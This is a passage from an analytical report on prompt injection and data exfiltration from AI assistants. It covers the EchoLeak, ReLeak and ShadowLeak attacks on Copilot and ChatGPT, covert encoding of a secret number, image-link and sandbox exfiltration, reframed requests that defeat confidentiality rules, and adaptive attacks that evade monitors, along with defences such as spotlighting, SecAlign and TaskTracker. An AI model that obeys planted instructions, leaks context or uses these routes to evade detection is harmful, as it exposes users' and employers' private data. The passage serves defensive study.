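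A trained classifier could also sometimes infer personal facts from messages that didn't state them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote routine messages with a random selection of facts about an invented user in its context. One message explained a change in the user's productivity without mentioning that the user had read two books about adoption, but the classifier inferred that this fact was in the context. A language model that looked for facts stated in the text caught 8.2% of the facts that were in the context and wrongly flagged 2.4% of those that weren't. At the same false-alarm rate, the classifier caught 14.0%. It still missed most of the facts, and the test covered only one user profile.

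Deliberate encoding is the more practical danger for a scope violation. In a separate experiment, Fairoze and colleagues instructed a personal assistant to encode a made-up nine-digit Social Security number in a harmless-looking feature of its replies. They recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 trials on Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither model had disclosed it when simply asked. While working on the encoding, Claude wrote out the real number in 69 of its 70 trials and Gemini in none. A filter that read all of Claude's output could therefore have caught the number in nearly every Claude trial.

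Finding 61,400 in a reply to a stranger is good evidence of a leak, but a filter that searches for that figure can rule out only an exact copy. Dong and colleagues counted only exact copies in their main experiment, as did *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, so both may have missed disclosures in other forms.

### Signals before the answer

A model that is about to disclose its context may show signs of it before it writes anything. In *The Model's Tell*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) looked for such signs. After the user's request, they added a short sentence in which the model says it will reveal its system prompt or the retrieved passages. They measured the probability the model assigned to each token in this sentence, without having the model generate it, and a small classifier turned those probabilities into a risk score.

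The researchers tested 11 open models with 8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless request. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC was at least 0.94 for every model, including on attacks and protected texts that the classifier had never seen. It was much lower when the added sentence was an unrelated one about planning a weekend trip, so the sentence's meaning mattered.

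To see whether the score reflected something inside the model, Zhang and colleagues experimented on Llama 3.1 8B. They took its internal numbers at the last token of the prompt and averaged them separately for attacks that succeeded and attacks that failed. The difference between the averages gives a direction, *v*. They then changed the model's internal numbers *h* to

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Positive values of *α* generally raised both the risk score and the share of protected text in the answer, and negative values lowered both. This is good evidence that the score is connected to an internal state that affects leakage, though only in one small model. That state may combine several tendencies, such as complying with instructions and repeating text.

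The signal appears even without instruction training. In three model families, versions trained only to continue text gave an average AUROC of 0.981, against 0.991 for versions trained to follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the signal is probably a general property of predicting the next token.

Attackers can also evade detection. One who knew the classifier and could compute against the model's weights cut its detection rate for successful leaks from 78% to 8%. Adding a second classifier that the attacker hadn't prepared for raised the rate to 98%, but it fell to 76% once the attacker prepared for both.

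In all the leakage tests, the user's own request contained the attack. In some of them the protected text was retrieved passages, as in the payroll case, so the finding that a model's state changes before it discloses such passages may well carry over to planted text, but the detection rates may not. A preliminary test on instructions hidden in documents gave an AUROC of 0.971, but it used a different added sentence and a separately trained classifier, and it measured whether a document contained an attack, not whether the model disclosed anything. In the main tests, the classifier also had to separate attacks from harmless requests. In the payroll case, the employee's request is harmless and a retrieved passage contains the attack, so the model may be about to answer the question and disclose the salary in the same reply.

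## How disclosed data leaves the assistant

Suppose the model follows the planted text and adds the colleague's salary of 61,400 to its answer about leave pay. The answer appears on the screen of the employee, who had permission to see the salary. The stranger has learned nothing yet, and steals the figure only if something sends it to a place the stranger can read.

Matsuoka (2026) describes an extreme case in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. A model on a machine with no network connection cannot "phone home", even if someone has built malicious behaviour into its weights.

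Most assistants do have a network connection, and a web request sends data as well as fetching it. To load a picture, a browser sends a server the picture's address, which can contain almost any text. If the address of a picture on the stranger's server includes the salary, the server receives the salary as soon as the browser requests the picture, even if the picture doesn't exist, and will normally keep a record of the request. Web standards recommend that software accept addresses of at least 8,000 characters, which leaves room for roughly a thousand words of English in one request.

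Data can leave an assistant through the software that displays its text, even if the model has no tool for sending it. When Aim Labs found EchoLeak, according to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot could not send emails on its own. The model only wrote text, and the software that displayed the text made the outside connection. Matsuoka contrasts chat-only assistants, whose disclosures ordinarily stay in the text they generate, with agents that can choose an outside destination and act on it. That contrast is useful but a little too simple for cases like EchoLeak. A developer therefore has to know what every later component will do with the model's output, as well as which tools the model has.

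One of those later components may be a person. In Bhatt and colleagues' example, Alice sends Bob a draft without noticing the revenue figure in it.

### Four ways out

The routes that need no careless person to send the data differ in which component contacts the outside, and when.

| Route | What contacts the outside | When | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link in an answer | The user's browser | When the user follows the link | Click |
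| Image or other outside content in an answer | The browser or application showing the answer | As the answer appears | Nothing |
| Link inside a file the assistant creates | A server that processes the file | Later, perhaps after the chat has ended | Nothing |
| Tool call or program | Usually the assistant's own servers | While the assistant is working | Nothing, unless the assistant asks for approval |

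A link is the least reliable route for an attacker because the user may ignore it. An image does not require a click, because chat interfaces display images alongside text and the browser requests each one automatically. This can make an attack zero-click, meaning that it needs no action from the victim beyond ordinary use of the assistant.

Data that the assistant writes to a file may leave later, when software opens the file. Office software often opens stored documents in the background, for example to prepare a preview or add them to a search index. If a document refers to a resource on an outside server, the software may request it even if the employee never opens the document.

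Tools are the most direct route for disclosed data to leave the assistant, and the hardest to distinguish from normal work. An agent researching a question on the web may make dozens of requests, and one containing a salary looks much like the others.

Where a request starts also determines who could notice it. A firm can monitor traffic from its employees' computers, but it usually can't see what an AI company's servers send. In the ShadowLeak attack, which the security company Radware published in September 2025, an email planted in a user's Gmail account made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send personal data from OpenAI's servers. OpenAI had fixed the flaw before Radware published it.

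### EchoLeak, from email to outside request

EchoLeak is CVE-2025-32711 in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list of publicly known software flaws. The attack used the image route, and the data passed through five stages.

| Stage | What happened | Microsoft's control |
|---|---|---|
| Email | An outsider sent an employee an email containing planted text | A classifier to keep planted instructions away from the model |
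| Question | The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question | None needed |
| Retrieval | Copilot put the email and internal data in the same context window | A permission check, which worked as designed |
| Disclosure | The model wrote sensitive data into the address of an outside image in its answer | Removal of outside links from answers; citation of sources |
| Automatic request | The application showing the answer asked for the image, and the data reached the attacker's server | A browser policy on where images may load from |

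The classifier, link removal, browser policy and source citation all failed. Aim Labs used RAG spraying to get its email retrieved.

The classifier examined incoming text for signs of prompt injection. If it missed something, the link filter was meant to clean the model's answer before the employee saw it. The browser policy, or content security policy, is a list of allowed image sources that a web page gives to the browser, which refuses to load images from anywhere else. Copilot also normally cites the documents behind an answer, so a stranger's email among the sources might have made the employee suspicious. The citation failure didn't help the data get out, but it removed the best clue that anything had happened.

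Three controls in a row offer less protection against an attacker who can work on them one at a time than against one who tries things at random. If each control independently stopped 90% of random attacks, only one attack in a thousand would get past all three. Aim Labs instead found a way past each control separately, then combined them into a working attack. Ravia describes an early version in which the employee had to click a link. A later one loaded an image automatically but worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The final version needed neither a click nor an accepted invitation.

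As far as Aim Labs knew, no administrator setting or user habit would have prevented the attack. It worked whether the employee asked a single question or held a longer conversation.

Aim Labs built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft's security team. Microsoft reserved the catalogue number on 9 April, and Reddy and Gujral date the first repairs to the same month. Microsoft completed the fix in May by changing its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft's advisory and Aim Labs' research came out together on 11 June. About four months passed between the report and the full fix, although Reddy and Gujral describe the patches as emergency patches. Copilot's customers did not know of the risk during those months.

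### Why the same flaw scored 9.3 and 7.5

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5, both using version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). GCVE's public catalogue entry for the flaw, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), shows the ratings behind each score.

They agree on most points. An attacker could work over the network, with little difficulty, without an account and without any action by the user. The loss of confidentiality was high, and the flaw didn't affect whether Copilot was available. CVSS turns the answers about how easy the attack is into numbers and multiplies them:

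exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

The disagreement is over impact. NVD saw only a loss of confidentiality, which CVSS values at 0.56. Its calculation was

impact = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60

and 3.60 + 3.89 is 7.49, which rounds up to 7.5.

Microsoft also recorded a low loss of integrity, meaning that the attacker could alter something, and CVSS values that at 0.22. The two losses combine as

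*L* = 1 − (1 − 0.56)(1 − 0.22) ≈ 0.657

Microsoft marked the "scope" as changed, too. In CVSS, a changed scope means that a flaw in one component harms something under a different security authority. It has nothing to do with the term "scope violation". A changed scope brings in a different formula for impact and an extra multiplier:

impact ≈ 7.52 × (*L* − 0.029) ≈ 4.72

score ≈ 1.08 × (4.72 + 3.89) ≈ 9.3

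(The full impact formula subtracts one more term, which is too small to matter here.)

Changing only the scope rating would have raised NVD's score to 8.6, closing more than half of the gap with Microsoft's. Whether the scope changed depends on whether one treats Copilot and the mailbox as a single system. Microsoft's integrity rating is defensible because the planted text changed Copilot's answer, though not the firm's files. The difference between the scores does not come from any disagreement about what the attack could steal.

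Neither score reflects how often Copilot would retrieve the email or follow its instructions. CVSS measures how bad a successful attack would be and how hard it is to carry out, so a score of 9.3 does not mean that 93% of attacks succeed.

The formula lowers NVD's 7.5 to 6.5 if the victim has to click something. SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), which researchers at the security company Varonis disclosed in June 2026, has a score of 6.5. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, one click on a genuine Microsoft link made Copilot search the user's mail and files, and what it found left through an image in the answer. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and reported no evidence of malicious use.

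### ReLeak and the cost of new abilities

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), a sequel to EchoLeak, presented three more zero-click chains in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Cato AI Labs published it on 3 December 2026. The same team had published EchoLeak as Aim Labs, before Cato Networks, a network security company, bought Aim Security in September 2025.

All three chains began as EchoLeak did, with an email the employee never had to open and an ordinary question that led Copilot to retrieve it. According to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), Microsoft's defences against prompt injection stopped none of them. The chains differed in how the data got out.

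| Route | Catalogue number | What contacted the outside | Fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images in answers | CVE-2026-124115 | A Microsoft server, after the browser asked for an image | 15 November |
| Generated files | CVE-2026-124132 | Microsoft's background file processing | 11 November |
| Code sandbox | CVE-2026-78501 | A program that Copilot ran | 17 September |

AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), a summary of reporting by the security news site BleepingComputer, gives the same three repair dates. Cato had reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so Microsoft closed the sandbox route four to seven weeks after the report and each of the others after about 12 to 16 weeks. As with EchoLeak, Microsoft made the repairs on its own servers.

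The image route shows how hard it is to block a channel permanently. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a Russian news report, compares this route to the one in SearchLeak, except that SearchLeak needed at least one click. By then, data had left Copilot through images in three separately reported attacks in 18 months.

In the file route, Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document that contained an outside link with confidential data in it. In Cato's tests, Microsoft's servers sent the data out one to eight minutes after the chat ended, even if nobody opened the document. Someone who checked only the chat could have found a correct answer and no sign of a leak.

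The third route ran through a sandbox, an isolated environment in which Copilot can run code, such as a short program it writes to total the columns of a spreadsheet. Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that these environments have no network traffic in or out, but the researchers broke the isolation and sent data directly to an outside server.

Another team had escaped Copilot's sandbox that summer. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) described an attack that began when a user asked about a malicious document. The attacker then had a live connection to the user's chat and could send further prompts, read the replies and decide what to ask next. In EchoLeak, the attacker had to put every instruction in the email beforehand and hope that the context held something valuable. With a two-way connection, an attacker who found only a leave policy could ask Copilot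 for payroll files instead.

According to Antipov, the severity score for the sandbox flaw in ReLeak rose from 7.4 to 8.6 on review. Under the CVSS formula, a flaw with a changed scope and a high loss of confidentiality can score 8.6 if the user doesn't have to act and 7.4 if the user does. Other combinations of ratings can also produce these scores, but the reviewers may have decided that asking Copilot an ordinary question doesn't count as the victim's action. Microsoft and NVD both made that assumption when they scored EchoLeak.

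ReLeak's routes follow the growth of the product. Copilot could already display images, and as it gained the abilities to write files and run code, each of these gave data another way out. An attacker needs only one. If *pᵢ* is the chance that route *i* has an undiscovered flaw, and the flaws are independent, then

P(at least one open route) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) ⋯ (1 − *pₙ*)

Adding a route by which data can leave an assistant either raises the risk that at least one route is open or leaves it unchanged. For example, if each route independently had a 10% chance of being open, an assistant with three routes would have a 27% chance of having at least one open. The 10% figure is invented, and real flaws may well share causes, in which case the chances would not be independent.

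Such flaws may also be getting easier to find, because researchers and attackers can both automate the work. Antipov reports that Cato's researchers directed AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempts.

Faisal quotes Cato's conclusion that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products, so it benefits from that conclusion. But three working attack chains in a product that Microsoft had already repaired once are still good evidence for it.

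### Counting requests at the attacker's end

The Copilot demonstrations prove that the routes existed but don't show how often an attack gets data out. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, February 2026), a study from eBay, measured this on a small test system by counting the requests that reached a simulated attacker's server.

The agent ran on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba. In each run, the user asked the agent to summarise a web page. The agent's software automatically fetched the page and added its text to the context, which also held a secret API key, a credential that lets one program use another. The page included a planted instruction to make a web request containing the key.

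The researchers planted instructions in the page's title, hidden description, body or link text. The agent reached the page directly or through redirects, where one address forwards the visitor to another. The instructions were to send the secret whole or in four parts. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

At least one request reached the attacker's server in 423 runs, or 88%. The rate was 0.88 when the agent went directly to the page and 0.89 with redirects, so redirects made no real difference. Splitting the secret mattered much more:

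| How the agent was to send the secret | Runs with a request to the attacker | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | 238 of 240 | 99% |
| In four parts | 185 of 240 | 77% |

The overall figure therefore averages an attack that almost always succeeds with a less reliable one. An attacker might still prefer to split the secret, because software that inspects requests one at a time would find only a few characters in each, which could pass for routine technical data. Splitting the secret takes longer instructions, with more steps that a small model could get wrong.

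In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked harmless, so a tester who read only the answers would have missed almost all of those attacks. Lan and colleagues therefore argue that testers should treat network traffic as evidence in its own right.

A request to the attacker's server does not prove that the secret arrived. The agent's first request contained sensitive data in 97% of runs when it was told to send the whole key, but in 26% when it was told to split the key. Lan and colleagues report 16% for the first three requests together, which is impossible under their own definition because a run that leaks in its first request has also leaked within its first three. They also define a measure of how often all four parts arrive but report no result for it. The 77% is evidence that the agent usually tried to send something, but not that the attacker could usually reassemble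 the key.

None of the study's 120 runs with harmless pages sent a request to the attacker's server. By the usual statistical bound, the true rate without planted text is below about 2.5%. This resembles the swap test, but an agent reading a harmless page has no reason to know the attacker's address, so a zero was almost guaranteed. Counting all outside requests that contained the key would have been a stricter test, because it would also have caught the agent sending the key elsewhere.

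Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they made conditions easy for the attacker. The secret was in plain view, the system prompt contained little beyond the format for tool calls, and the agent always read the malicious page. They also call their success rates a lower bound because their planted text was simple. But the rates aren't necessarily a lower bound for real products, because cleverer wording might raise them while a better-protected assistant might lower them.

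They argue that larger models could be more vulnerable because such models follow instructions and use tools more reliably, but their study didn't test this. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest the opposite for simple attacks, since much stronger models followed instructions planted in emails far less often. The 88% figure comes from one small model under favourable conditions, so it can't serve as an estimate for Copilot or any other commercial assistant.

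### Has anyone lost data this way?

EchoLeak and ReLeak worked in a product that companies were using, but nobody has identified a customer who lost data to either. Microsoft told reporters that it had found no evidence of attackers using EchoLeak, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Ravia makes the stronger claim that Microsoft had confirmed that no customers were affected. Cato said that it knew of no ReLeak victims or real attacks when it published.

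Finding no evidence of theft is less reassuring for these attacks than for most, because a successful one could leave the employee with a normal answer, perhaps a broken image, and no citation of the stranger's email. The victim's employer would have had little to look for. Microsoft was better placed to detect a theft, because its servers handled the retrieval and passed on some of the outside requests, but the value of its assurance depends on what those servers recorded. Microsoft also has an interest in reporting no harm, and the companies that find the flaws have an interest in making them sound serious.

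Official records add little. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency listed exploitation of EchoLeak as "none" on 14 June 2025, three days after publication. A statistical forecast from November 2026 in the same catalogue entry gives a 7% chance that attackers will try to exploit the flaw within 30 days, higher than for about 94% of listed flaws. That forecast is a poor guide to the risk, because Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak on its own servers 18 months earlier. Such forecasts are better suited to software that customers install and may forget to update.

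Matsuoka's scale for grading evidence helps distinguish demonstrations from attacks. Level A covers mechanisms that researchers build and measure in controlled conditions, and *Silent Egress* belongs there. Level B covers weaknesses found in real systems without proof of malicious use, and EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak fit this level. Level C requires a confirmed incident, such as the transfer of a real user's information or damage to a system outside a laboratory, and none of the Copilot attacks has reached it.

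In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported another demonstration from Varonis, called CoSnitch, which used malicious links and false entries in Copilot's memory to leak data. Microsoft fixed that flaw on its servers as well. Such demonstrations strengthen the case that criminals could steal data this way, but they do not move the evidence from level B to level C because they come from researchers who were looking for flaws and reported them.

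Matsuoka's review, which covers sources up to 5 August 2026, includes other kinds of real incidents involving AI agents, such as malicious software packages that spread by themselves, destructive instructions, and agents that crossed the boundaries set for them. Several of these meet the standard for level C. They show that agents with access to real systems can cause real damage, but they are not evidence that anyone has used a planted email to steal data from an assistant's context window.

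## Defences that train, instruct or screen the model

Blocking an exit for the data stops a scope violation only at its last stage, after the model has followed the stranger's instructions. To stop it sooner, developers also mark untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, train the model to ignore instructions in that text, or use a detector to look for attacks. All of these measures let the assistant retrieve the email along with the payroll memo, so the salary is safe only if a model or a detector judges the email correctly.

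### Marking untrusted text

The simplest measure changes only the prompt. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft tested three versions in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). In the mildest, the assistant's code puts a symbol before and after the untrusted document. In the second, called datamarking, the code replaces every space in the document with an unusual character, so the mark runs throughout. In the strongest, it encodes the whole document, for example in base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. The system prompt explains the marking and instructs the model never to obey the marked text.

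Hines and colleagues made 1,000 documents, each with a simple planted instruction to reply with one keyword. Without a defence, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the instruction more than half the time. Putting symbols at both ends of the document roughly halved that rate. When the task was to summarise the document, datamarking reduced the rate to 3.1% and encoding reduced it to zero. But GPT-3.5 Turbo performed much worse on ordinary tasks when the text was encoded, so the researchers recommended encoding only for the most capable models, such as GPT-4.

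A year later, Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reported that spotlighting works mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an attack. Hines and colleagues had meant the marks to show the model where text came from, but the evidence of role confusion gives reason to doubt that markers do this reliably. If Google is right, spotlighting should do little against an attacker who writes an ordinary office request, because the request contains no unusual phrase to break up.

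### Ranking instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried to train the distinction into the model. They introduced the ranking that puts the system prompt first and retrieved text last. The model learns to follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones, as when a user asks a sales chatbot to speak Spanish. Otherwise, the model learns to answer as though it had never seen the instruction. The training treated every instruction in web pages and tool results as one to ignore.

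Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way and reported that robustness improved by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training. The model also refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks. The researchers expected powerful attacks to keep working.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking exactly. Going down from the top, let *B*ᵢ₋₁ be the set of responses still allowed and *C*ᵢ the set that satisfies the next role's instructions. Then

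*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets overlap, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if they don't

A lower-ranked instruction therefore applies unless it is impossible to follow it together with the higher-ranked ones. The payroll assistant can follow the stranger's instruction and the higher-ranked ones, so the rule, read literally, allows the stranger's instruction. The blanket policy of 2024 would block that instruction, but it would also block instructions that agents need.

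Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini on conflicts between instructions of different ranks while an attacking model kept revising its attempts. GPT-5 Mini's average score on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score on OpenAI's internal test of planted instructions rose from 44% to 100%, but the attacks in that test were fixed in advance.

### Training on planted instructions

Researchers led by Sizhe Chen and David Wagner at the University of California, Berkeley, train models on documents that contain planted instructions. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gave the model one channel for the prompt and another for data, and trained it to answer only the prompt. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) reported that an attack that searched automatically for effective planted text still succeeded against StruQ more than half the time.

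SecAlign also teaches the model what a bad answer looks like. Each training example has an input *x* with a planted instruction, a good answer *g* to the user's request, and a bad answer *b* to the planted one. Training minimises

−log σ( *β* log [π(*g* | *x*) / π₀(*g* | *x*)] − *β* log [π(*b* | *x*) / π₀(*b* | *x*)] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, *β* is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity falls as the model makes the good answer more likely, and the bad one less likely, than the original model did. After training, simple attacks always failed, and the success rate of automated searches was mostly under 10%.

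SecAlign training can make a model much worse at ordinary tasks. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied it to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and the share of ordinary tasks the model completed in AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools, fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign had always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore whichever instruction came last, even when it was the user's. Meta-SecAlign moved about half of the planted instructions to the beginning and used the model's own answers as training examples. The resulting model completed 84.5% of tasks, and planted instructions succeeded in 1.9% of tests.

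But those planted instructions used fixed wording. In an adaptive test, the attacker can study the defence and adjust. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) ran one in *SecOPD* on Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B. When the model had Meta-SecAlign's training, fixed attacks succeeded 28.9% of the time. An attacking model trained to beat that target, with ten tries at each example, succeeded 94.0% of the time, almost as often as against the undefended model (97.9%). Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attackers defeat most published defences.

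Peng and colleagues trace part of the weakness to answers that respond to both the user and the attacker, as the payroll reply does. SecAlign's method treats a whole answer as good or bad and has no place for a mixture. SecOPD scores each token instead. The model writes an answer with the planted text in its context, and the original model, which sees the same input without that text, rates every token:

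score = log P(token | clean input) − log P(token | input with planted text)

Suppose the model in training gives the first token of the salary a probability of 0.60, while the original model, prompted without the stranger's request for pay figures, gives it 0.01. The token's score is log(0.01/0.60), or about −4.1, so training discourages it. If both models give a token in the explanation of leave pay a probability of 0.90, its score is zero, and training neither encourages nor discourages it. With this method, the adaptive attack succeeded in 9.0% of cases.

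*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar idea with training on much stronger attacks. On AgentDojo, an attacker with 800 attempts at each task succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against SecPO and 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. In the paper's comparison, SecPO was about as secure as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This is progress, but the earlier methods in this series also looked strong until somebody tried a better attack. SecPO also doesn't cover cases where the model should follow some instructions in the data, as an office assistant often must.

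### The same request in different words

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, showed that a lot can depend on wording alone. They gave an agent a made-up secret, a rule against revealing it to the user or sending it anywhere but one trusted address, and a web page to summarise. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent kept the secret when the page was clean and leaked it when the page contained planted text, a criterion close to the swap test.

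The first set of planted texts contained ten fairly obvious kinds of request for the secret. A second set contained requests for the same disclosure, but disguised the secret as a routine technical value or made the destination look trusted.

| Model | Obvious requests | Reframed requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
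| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.0% | 27.5% |

GPT-4o, the most capable model tested, appeared completely safe when the requests were obvious, but it disclosed data when they were reframed. Reframing also sharply raised the disclosure rate for every other model except Mistral. All six models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models, but the warning about fixed tests still applies.

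The rates also depend heavily on the exact wording. On GPT-4o, the success rates of five rewrites of one successful request ranged from 0 to 100%, averaging 52%. An attacker who tried three of them would have had about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. Inventing a new approach was much harder, and 13 newly written requests failed in all 130 runs.

Rahman and Kim then changed the confidentiality rule in GPT-4o's instructions and repeated the reframed requests:

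| Rule | Leaks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No confidentiality rule | 61 of 160 | 38.1% |
| Ordinary rule | 51 of 160 | 31.9% |
| List of forbidden uses, plus a ban on passing on the secret "in any form" | 0 of 120 | 0% |
| List of forbidden uses alone | 39 of 80 | 48.8% |

The ordinary rule had almost no effect. It had given 40.0% in the earlier run of the same test, so a six-point difference could easily be chance. The broad rule worked on every wording tried, but removing its catch-all phrase undid the benefit. Such a phrase is worth adding, and a developer can do it in a minute. But the result comes from one model and a small set of requests, and nobody revised those requests to get around the broad rule.

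A trained defence did no better than the ordinary rule. In a separate test with tools, a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with SecAlign leaked data in 32.5% of cases, compared with 21.2% for the undefended model. Each figure comes from a single run of the test, so the results are too noisy to show that the training made things worse. The same SecAlign model resisted all 20 attempts at a standard attack of the kind it was built to stop, so the defence was working as designed.

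The best result came from a detector for which Rahman and Kim asked GPT-4o mini only whether a page contained an instruction to disclose, log, sign, encode or transmit a secret. It flagged all 80 reframed pages and no clean ones, although the same model had leaked the secret in 62.5% of runs when it was the agent. The 100% detection rate is an upper bound, because the detector's prompt described what these attacks did and nobody tested it against attacks written to evade it. The clean pages were also an easier test for false alarms than an office mailbox full of legitimate requests for information.

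The ChatGPT product leaked data in none of 48 trials with similar pages. Its protection could have come from a detector, a different model or something else that the test couldn't reveal.

### Screening text and activations

An input classifier is a detector that needs less computation. It scores each incoming text, and the assistant discards any that score above a threshold. The EchoLeak email got past the classifier Microsoft used in Copilot, called XPIA after "cross-prompt injection attempt". Reddy and Gujral recommend continually updating such classifiers with known attack patterns. That should catch repeated attacks, but it may miss a planted request for pay figures that looks like normal business.

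TaskTracker, developed partly at Microsoft, looks at the model instead of the text. It records the model's activations, the internal numbers *h*, before and after the model reads the outside material, and computes

score = *w* · (*h*after − *h*before) + *b*

where the developer has learned *w* and *b* from examples with and without attacks. A high score suggests that the material has changed what the model is trying to do. TaskTracker needs access to the model's internal numbers, so a firm that only rents a model through an online service can't run it on that model.

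In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) compared these defences by inviting the public to attack a simulated email assistant. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions in two phases, writing emails meant to make the assistant send a message of its own. Participants knew which defence they faced and learned which steps of an attack had worked, but they could not see the model's output.

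The first phase combined four scenarios, five defences and two models. The fourth scenario tested a complete scope violation, including exfiltration. The user asked about a budget, the assistant retrieved ten emails, and the attacker's email had to make the assistant send out a profit forecast from one of the other emails. The first two columns below show results for this scenario, with success rates for GPT-4o mini only. For the last column, the researchers later ran the detectors on 25,323 first-phase emails from all scenarios, each of which had made a model call the sending tool.

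| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average failed attempts before first success | Emails caught in later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Prompt Shield classifier | 60.0% | 55 | 60.4% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | Not reported | Not a detector |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 165 | 76.1% |
| Language model as judge | 31.8% | 535 | 99.4% |
| All together | 16.6% | Not reported | 99.8% |

The averages include only teams that eventually succeeded, and a few very persistent teams raise them. The ranking is still consistent, with the classifier, the only one of these defences designed purely to recognise attack text, doing worst. An updated version caught 67.8% of the first-phase emails but only 48.7% of the second-phase emails, when participants had to find new approaches. TaskTracker improved to 99.8% on the second-phase emails when it used a newer model's activations.

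TaskTracker's result is encouraging, but the participants could not optimise their attacks directly against the detector. When an attacker could do this against Zhang and colleagues' detector, which also relied on signals from the model, it missed most successful leaks.

Emails from the challenge also worked on models that had done well in other tests. GPT-5 followed planted instructions in at most 0.5% of cases in the tool-use tests that Meta-SecAlign's developers ran. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed challenge emails, GPT-5 followed the instructions in 22.8% of cases and the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model did so in 32.0%. Later models may be less vulnerable. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 new emails using techniques from the challenge, without revising any that failed. Of these, 18% worked on GPT-5.4 mini and 2% on GPT-5.2.

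### Low rates and repeated attempts

The judge caught 99.4% of working attacks, yet almost a third of teams got past it because they could keep trying. The chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts, as it did with repeated questions to the payroll assistant. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The 78.8% attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign over 800 attempts corresponds to a constant rate of only 0.19% per attempt, which would look like a solved problem if a vendor reported it alone.

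Real attack attempts are not independent, and Guo and colleagues' study shows how much that can matter. They paid 127 people to attack GPT-5 Mini, offered bonuses for success and let them revise their attacks. The attackers acted as users trying to override higher-ranked instructions, so the results don't measure how often planted emails succeed.

| Model | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt | Tasks broken | Prediction if independent |
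|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 33 | 1.5% | 36.2% | 39% |
| After hierarchy training | 52 | 0.4% | 11.7% | 19% |
| After training, with an output monitor | 43 | 0.2% | 7.1% | 8% |

Assuming that attempts are independent overestimates the danger here, probably because some tasks were easy and many attempts went into others that were nearly impossible. The assumption can also underestimate the danger if an attacker learns from failures and so has a better chance on the next attempt. A stranger can also send one email to each of 100 employees instead of 100 emails to one.

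Defenders reply that no single measure has to be perfect, because each one makes attacks harder and several together leave fewer gaps. The table from the email challenge supports this view, since the share of teams that beat the combined defences was about half the share that beat the judge alone. In the second phase, with improved defences, nobody beat the full combination on GPT-4o mini. Wording that hides an attack also seems to weaken it. About 12% of the first-phase emails that detectors flagged would otherwise have achieved the full goal, compared with 2% of those that no detector flagged.

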